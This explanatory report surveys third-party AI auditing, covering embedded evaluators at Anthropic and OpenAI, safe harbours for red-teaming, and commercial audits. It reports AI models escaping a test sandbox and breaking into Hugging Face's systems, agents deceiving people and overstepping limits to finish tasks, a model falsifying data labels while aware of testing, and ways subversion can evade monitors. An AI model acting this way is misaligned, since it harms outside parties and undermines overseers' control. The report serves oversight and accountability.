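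Time may limit audits more than money does. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an AAL-2 audit that began with one model could easily end after the next was released. Auditors could save time by studying the company's management and security continuously, which would leave less to check for each new model.

### Why access is not enough

Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) discusses how to ensure that the results are useful.

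Suppose an assessor reads 1,000 internal documents and reports that the company takes safety seriously. A reader can't tell whether the company chose the documents, what the assessor was looking for, or what would have changed her conclusion. The report would be much better evidence if she had picked documents at random and decided beforehand what would count against a specific claim. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as auditors do in other fields.

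Assessors also have to be free to publish unfavorable results. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and access.

Even these conditions may not make assessors independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's detailed standard for evaluators can't stop the hope of future access from influencing their findings. An evaluator may fear that it won't be invited back if its report is critical. Deeper access could make this worse, because evaluators have more to lose when the access they depend on is rare. Brundage and colleagues recognise the same danger, which is a good reason not to let companies alone decide which evaluators return.

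### Testing without permission

Researchers can avoid depending on a company's goodwill by testing its public product without asking. But they get only black-box access, and they risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A banned researcher may be unable to finish a study or check whether the company has fixed the problem.

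An outside assessor may face legal action. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical controls on access to software. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the US Copyright Office clarified in 2024 that three common research techniques do not in themselves break this rule: using prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. But the government refused to grant a formal exemption, partly because it thought none was needed, and assessors can still face legal risk for using other techniques or under other laws.

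In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, according to CyberScoop. That helps researchers who find a way users' data could be stolen, but it may not help those who test whether a chatbot discriminates or produces sexual images of real people, because such work doesn't necessarily count as security research.

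*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to independent researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from legal action by the company if the researcher follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account from suspension. Both should cover any flaw in a system, including outputs that the terms of service prohibit, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, published a standard set of legal protections that companies can adopt for AI research.

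A criminal could claim to be a researcher to benefit from a company's promises not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts. For the promise not to sue, it helps to require people to follow disclosure rules, since a criminal is unlikely to report what they find. That promise can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, however. The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep. A researcher's harmful requests may look exactly like a criminal's, so the company has to know in advance who the researchers are or restore their accounts afterwards. Either way, it regains some control over who can test its products.

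Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. OpenAI invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, and rewards some of them. But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, company disclosure policies generally leave out non-security problems, such as discrimination. US law gives companies broad protection when they share information about cybersecurity threats, but it is less clear about other AI flaws.

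Sharing reports of attacks matters because the same attack can work on several companies' products. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an openly available model. Reporting such an attack to only one company may leave the others exposed, while publishing it may help criminals before anyone has fixed the flaw. A shared reporting channel could alert all the affected developers before the attack is made public.

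## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a frontier model for a few days or weeks shortly before its release, under a private agreement with the developer. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside the companies as embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. The companies' terms differ in how much the evaluators can see and what they can publish.

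### Short tests before release

METR's work with Anthropic is an example of the older arrangement. In June 2026, METR (2026) used an external interface to test Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR did not have enough harder tasks to find the limit of the model's ability. METR still concluded, based partly on general trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

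For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) had more information and access, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and ten business days with the model and its written reasoning. As with the later evaluation of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not pay for the work but could edit METR's summary.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, had only three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rate was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

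### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) rather than a single model. It investigated whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report and released it in May.

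METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity, where means are the harmful actions the agents were capable of. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

Motive is whether the agents might attempt something harmful. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

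Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR found that monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring, an early case of embedding.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Its findings about these limits depended on what agents were still bad at, so they were likely to go out of date quickly.

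The companies had no right to block the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But METR disclosed several ways the process had favoured the companies. For example, a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, without the public being told.

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions.

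METR stands by its conclusions, and these concessions probably matter little to its general findings about what AI agents could do in March. They matter more to readers who want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls, because METR avoided comparing the companies.

The pilot showed that an outside assessor could examine several rival companies without waiting for any of them to release a model. METR thinks periodic assessments like this are a much more promising way to evaluate the risk from misaligned AI than testing each model at its release. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

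### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. The models had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days. The models broke in to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

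OpenAI published its findings in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models had also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of the computing company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios adds that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents. The on-call staff investigated and decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation.

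OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). METR had described this behaviour in its report two months before the incident. OpenAI considers the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models, and says it was mainly caused by a highly capable research model used only internally.

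### The argument for embedding

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three general reasons why testing the final version of an AI model before release is not enough. It also points out that such a test could not have prevented models from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so much earlier in development.

The first is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. The second is that risk depends on both the model and the company's procedures, including whether the company monitors all internal uses and how staff respond to an alarm. The third is test awareness, which made Apollo's results on Astra hard to interpret.

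An embedded evaluator might still have missed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's own staff had seen a warning and let the evaluation continue. An outsider working at the company would have helped only if they could see the alert, had time to investigate it and could raise concerns with someone who could stop the test. But they would have had less reason than the company to keep the test running, and they could have told the public about the warning afterwards.

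OpenAI brought in METR to investigate after the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Such an investigation can establish what went wrong, but only after the company has noticed the problem and decided to invite someone in. An evaluator already inside the company can look for problems the company has not noticed.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier AI companies called for slower and more careful AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

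Evaluators quickly set out what they thought the pledges should mean in an open letter, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September. The letter lists five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent, meaning that an AI company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.

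The letter's third condition is openness about methods, findings and access. Companies could remove information only for limited reasons, such as protecting intellectual property, privacy or public safety, and evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The fourth is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when a reasonable evaluation reaches an unflattering conclusion. The fifth is access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

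The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people who work for evaluators, such as the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Some signatories were therefore asking for conditions that their own organisations would soon be negotiating. They have an interest in the outcome, but they also know from experience which terms hinder their work.

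### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic announced its first embedded partner on the day the letter came out. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

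Accenture's main qualification is that it knows how businesses use AI, because it helps them adopt it. That work could also make it hard for Accenture to meet the letter's first condition, since it would have a conflict of interest if much of this business depended on the developer it was evaluating.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and said it was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wanted evaluators to see that information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

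*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has a team of six at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto what they publish. They have company hardware and a workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Anthropic has no veto, but it can redact non-public information. In October 2026, METR had extensive access to such information to assess how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its main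 conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions did not prevent METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

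Readers have to take much of this on trust because they can't see the redacted evidence. METR says that a lot of it had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so another expert might have read it differently. In the spring pilot, METR had reported that the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR saw more at Anthropic in October, but the public saw less of the evidence behind its conclusions.

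### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during model training and internal use at OpenAI. According to the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the evaluators get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, versions of a model from different stages of training, and discussions with staff.

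The terms of three of the arrangements show how much "embedded" can vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine alignment or control | How well OpenAI's tests capture misaligned behaviour |
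| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Own conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | One report; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

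OpenAI has assured Apollo Research that it will not request redactions simply because the material is unfavourable. It can still ask Apollo to leave out the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can make of them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

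Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it could also keep an engineer's account of a skipped safety check out of the report if there was no other evidence.

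Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the six-week pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

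Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on an internal-only model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another one, it could not tell the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise disagreements with it. The committee could act on a warning about an internal model.

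METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can sample versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and records from the systems that monitor it for misalignment. METR will set its own priorities within these limits. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

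Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will examine the internal activity of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its assessments will mainly be for OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI is getting this help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

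### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo tests specific claims about safety, an approach it calls claim-based assessment. A developer states what it believes about its models, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each statement. This is more demanding than a general review because the developer has to commit to claims that could turn out to be false.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely. They all concern subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

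1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Apollo will assess these claims at OpenAI in two stages, with one public report on training incentives and another on the rest. Each claim needs different evidence. For the first claim, an evaluator could search the training records for cases where a model disabled a check and still received a high reward. An outsider who could only query the finished model would have to guess this from its behaviour. For the second claim, the evaluator can run its own tests and examine the developer's.

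One clear attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, but confirming it is very hard. Suppose an evaluator reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random from a million and finds no attempt. By the zero-failure calculation, up to about 0.1% of the transcripts, or about 1,000, could still contain one. A developer can search all million automatically, but the search will find only what its monitor can detect.

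The claims depend on one another. If a model can reason about subversion without anyone noticing, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence that it never attempted subversion. Clean test results also mean less if the model recognised the tests. An evaluator who confirmed three of the claims but could not assess the fourth might have to lower their confidence in the other three.

Claim-based assessment also tests only what the claims cover. All four of Apollo's claims could be true of a model that readily helps a criminal attack a power grid, because the model would be obeying its user rather than subverting its developer. Apollo chose its claims to address loss of control over AI, and evaluators assessing misuse would need different ones. A developer that wrote its own claims could also make them narrow enough to be sure of passing.

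### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four agreements and considers the partners credible, but he argues the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The critics are right about the access terms, because OpenAI gives each evaluator selected resources for an agreed purpose, while METR's team at Anthropic can work almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors.

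OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a separate White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks that may be true, but the announcement does not mention Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

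Limiting access to what an evaluation needs reduces the damage from a leak, and a team with six weeks could not examine a whole company anyway. But evaluators often do not know in advance what they will need. Suppose Transluce reads a transcript in which a model seems to hide a mistake, and wants to know whether the same thing happened in a training run outside the agreed scope. An employee could probably look it up that afternoon, but Transluce would have to ask OpenAI, which could refuse.

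The limits may already be affecting Apollo's pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at a group called Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Readers should be able to judge how serious the problem is from Apollo's two reports, because Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

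### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

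OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News, it also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

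The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

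In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to the news site *The Information* concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them with other companies as part of his work.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even a well-meaning employee can share too much with an evaluator, and a company can use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for being frank. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing personnel records, but outsiders cannot tell which happened here without those records.

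The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four evaluators it announced in November. But the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to allow candid one-to-one conversations with staff and to protect evaluators from retaliation, but it does not ask them to give the same protection to employees who talk to evaluators.

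## Commercial auditors, certification and who pays

Embedded evaluators work at only a few frontier developers. Other companies that want an outside opinion of an AI system usually hire a commercial auditor. The company being audited chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope of the audit and pays for it.

### From the first call to the report

A company may seek an audit because a law requires one, as New York City's does for some hiring tools, or because a customer, investor or insurer wants one. Suppose a bank will buy a company's software for ranking job applicants only after an independent audit. The seller asks three auditing firms for quotes and can compare both their prices and how lenient they seem.

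The seller and the chosen auditor then agree on the scope, including which version of the product to test, which groups to compare and which standard to apply. If they agree to compare only the selection rates of men and women, the audit won't show whether the software picks good employees. In *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) warns that customers may mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

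Next the auditor needs data, which mostly comes from the seller. The data often has gaps because many applicants don't state their race. After testing, the auditor usually shows the seller a draft, which lets the seller correct factual errors but also press for softer wording.

The audit contract determines who may publish the result. Often the client can publish the whole report, publish a summary or keep it private. If ten sellers commission audits and the four with bad results keep them private, the public will see only the six favourable ones.

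### Three auditing firms

ORCAA is a consulting firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of harmful algorithms. Clients pay for its work, which begins by asking which people a system could fail and how. HireVue, which sells video interviews and job assessments, hired ORCAA to review one use of its assessments, for early-career applicants. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit supported its claims about fairness. Critics objected that the announcement made a narrow audit sound like approval of HireVue's products generally. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early published audits of hiring tools and the incentives behind them, and concludes that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

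BABL AI, based in Iowa, audits hiring tools for bias and sells courses for people who want to become auditors. In these audits, the client typically supplies test results and documents, and BABL AI checks them against written criteria. This is closer to verification than to a fresh evaluation. It costs less than repeating all the tests, but the auditor is less likely to find a problem that the client's tests missed.

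Eticas, founded in Barcelona, does paid audits for clients, while its nonprofit arm investigates systems without their owners' cooperation. One investigation examined VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will be abused again. Eticas had no client who could limit its questions, but it also had no right to demand data. Without access to the system itself, it relied on public information and interviews, including with women whom VioGén had scored.

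Much larger companies also do this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. The company's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and don't measure, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into software.

### The pymetrics audit

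*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) discloses the terms of a client-funded audit in unusual detail. The client, pymetrics, sold software that screened job applicants by how they played a set of online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like the employer's best current staff. The company said it tested every model before use and deployed only those that met the four-fifths rule.

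In 2020 a team from Northeastern University investigated five questions:

1. Did the software apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Did the models use race or gender as an input?
3. Could a client's bad or manipulated data get a biased model past the test?
4. Did pymetrics have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Did the way it prepared data make the test misleading?

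The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups, such as Black women. They also did not investigate whether the games measured anything relevant to job performance, because they considered that beyond their expertise as computer scientists. The audit therefore could not establish whether the product worked. It also left out the company's yearly checks of models already in use.

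The auditors received source code, internal documents, the working files for seven completed projects, and the data for one of those projects. They chose their own tests and did not tell pymetrics in advance what the tests would be.

Pymetrics did well on the main questions. The code calculated the ratios correctly, the models did not use demographic data, and the auditors could not get a biased model past the test by manipulating a client's data. But the auditors found that the software did not prevent an employee from skipping the test and uploading a model. To guard against this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

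An obvious criticism is that pymetrics paid for the audit. Wilson and colleagues reply that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students might end up working for nothing. They took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before they delivered their findings. They also kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson posted the contract and budget on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement not to take a job with a pymetrics competitor.

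These terms prevented pymetrics from withholding payment after a bad result, but it still had influence over the audit's scope. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later tested what the audit had left out. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

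Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Of the 772 positions that could be tested for effects on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.80 and a difference too large to attribute to chance, even after correcting for the number of positions tested. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

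An average across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them, because different jobs may favor different groups. Suppose one job's model recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while another's recommends 50% and 60%. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the combined rates are 55% and 50%. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is then 0.91 overall, but only 0.67 for the first job.

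The findings of Wilson and of Bommasani can both be right. The auditors confirmed that pymetrics tested its models correctly on a reference group drawn from its database, but the people who later applied for a particular job may have differed from that group. An audit of the yearly checks might have revealed the problem, but those checks were outside the agreed scope.

The later study also has gaps. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and the data contain the models' recommendations rather than the employers' final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat a negative recommendation as a rejection because positions averaged about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read them all.

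### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company may show customers a certificate instead of an audit report. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and correct problems. Certification bodies, which are separate from the organisations that wrote the standard, check whether a company does these things by reading its documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

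The seller of the sepsis tool could hold this certificate even if the tool missed two-thirds of cases. The auditor would check that the seller had a procedure for measuring accuracy, followed it and acted on the results, but the standard doesn't set a minimum share of cases that a tool must catch. Similarly, when Schellman certified Anthropic under the standard in January 2025, it did not certify that any Claude model was safe.

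The certificate is still useful. An auditor can find out whether a company keeps a record of complaints without testing a model, and a company that keeps none will be slow to discover that its tool fails on the maternity ward. Customers should check which products and departments the certificate covers, and ask separately for test results.

### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and insurers

SOC 2 is another common way for software companies to reassure customers. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over matters such as data security and privacy. In the more demanding version, the firm also tests whether those controls worked over several months. Accountants developed SOC 2 for ordinary software and online services, so it wasn't designed to test how an AI agent behaves when someone tries to trick it.

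In 2026 the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist AI insurer, announced an offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to Desai, the certification includes technical testing, repeated every quarter as risks change.

If a customer-service agent can issue refunds, an accountant doing a SOC 2 audit might check who is allowed to change the refund system and whether it records every change. An AIUC-1 tester could try to persuade the agent to refund something the customer never bought. Quarterly retesting may reveal weaknesses introduced by updates, but it can miss a version because a frontier developer may replace the underlying model twice between tests.

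An insurer has a financial reason to want accurate tests. Suppose it charges $1 million a year for a policy that pays out $50 million if an agent causes a serious loss. Its expected payout is $500,000 a year if the yearly chance of a claim is 1%, but $2 million, more than it collects, if the chance is 4%. It would gladly spend $100,000 on an audit that could tell these cases apart.

Insurers could also create demand for audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes how insurers might require an audit before covering an AI developer or a business that relies on AI for important work. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, so that companies know whether they need separate cover.

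However, an insurer has little reason to investigate disasters that would cause far more damage than it would have to pay for. If the agent in the example caused $10 billion of damage, the insurer would still pay only $50 million. It also has little reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim, such as when a hiring tool wrongly rejects people who don't find out why. An insurer that writes its own standard may also be tempted to make it easy to meet, because more certified companies could mean more customers.

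### When the audited company pays

An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to please its client. Even without a bribe, it can accept a narrow scope, interpret a borderline result in the client's favor, or describe a serious fault as an area for improvement.

Brundage and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in an accounting scandal. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could lose both fees by upsetting Enron, and it was auditing some work it had helped to design. AI auditors face the same problem if they advise a company on its safeguards and then assess them.

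Evaluators of frontier models also depend on developers for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, says some evaluators have told her they watch what they say because they hope the companies will invite them again. She was speaking to the news organisation CalMatters, whose article Lost Coast Outpost also published as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

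Auditors that refuse payment from developers can still face questions about their independence. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. But Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well placed to evaluate models.

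Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust an evaluator with similar ties to the oil companies it assessed. In a follow-up post, he adds that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard does not cover recent employment or pending job offers, and lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed.

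His evidence shows that these ties exist, but not that they have changed any finding. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome. But outsiders can rarely tell whether an evaluator softened a report, so disclosure matters even when everyone involved is honest.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much payment can distort audits. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

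They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

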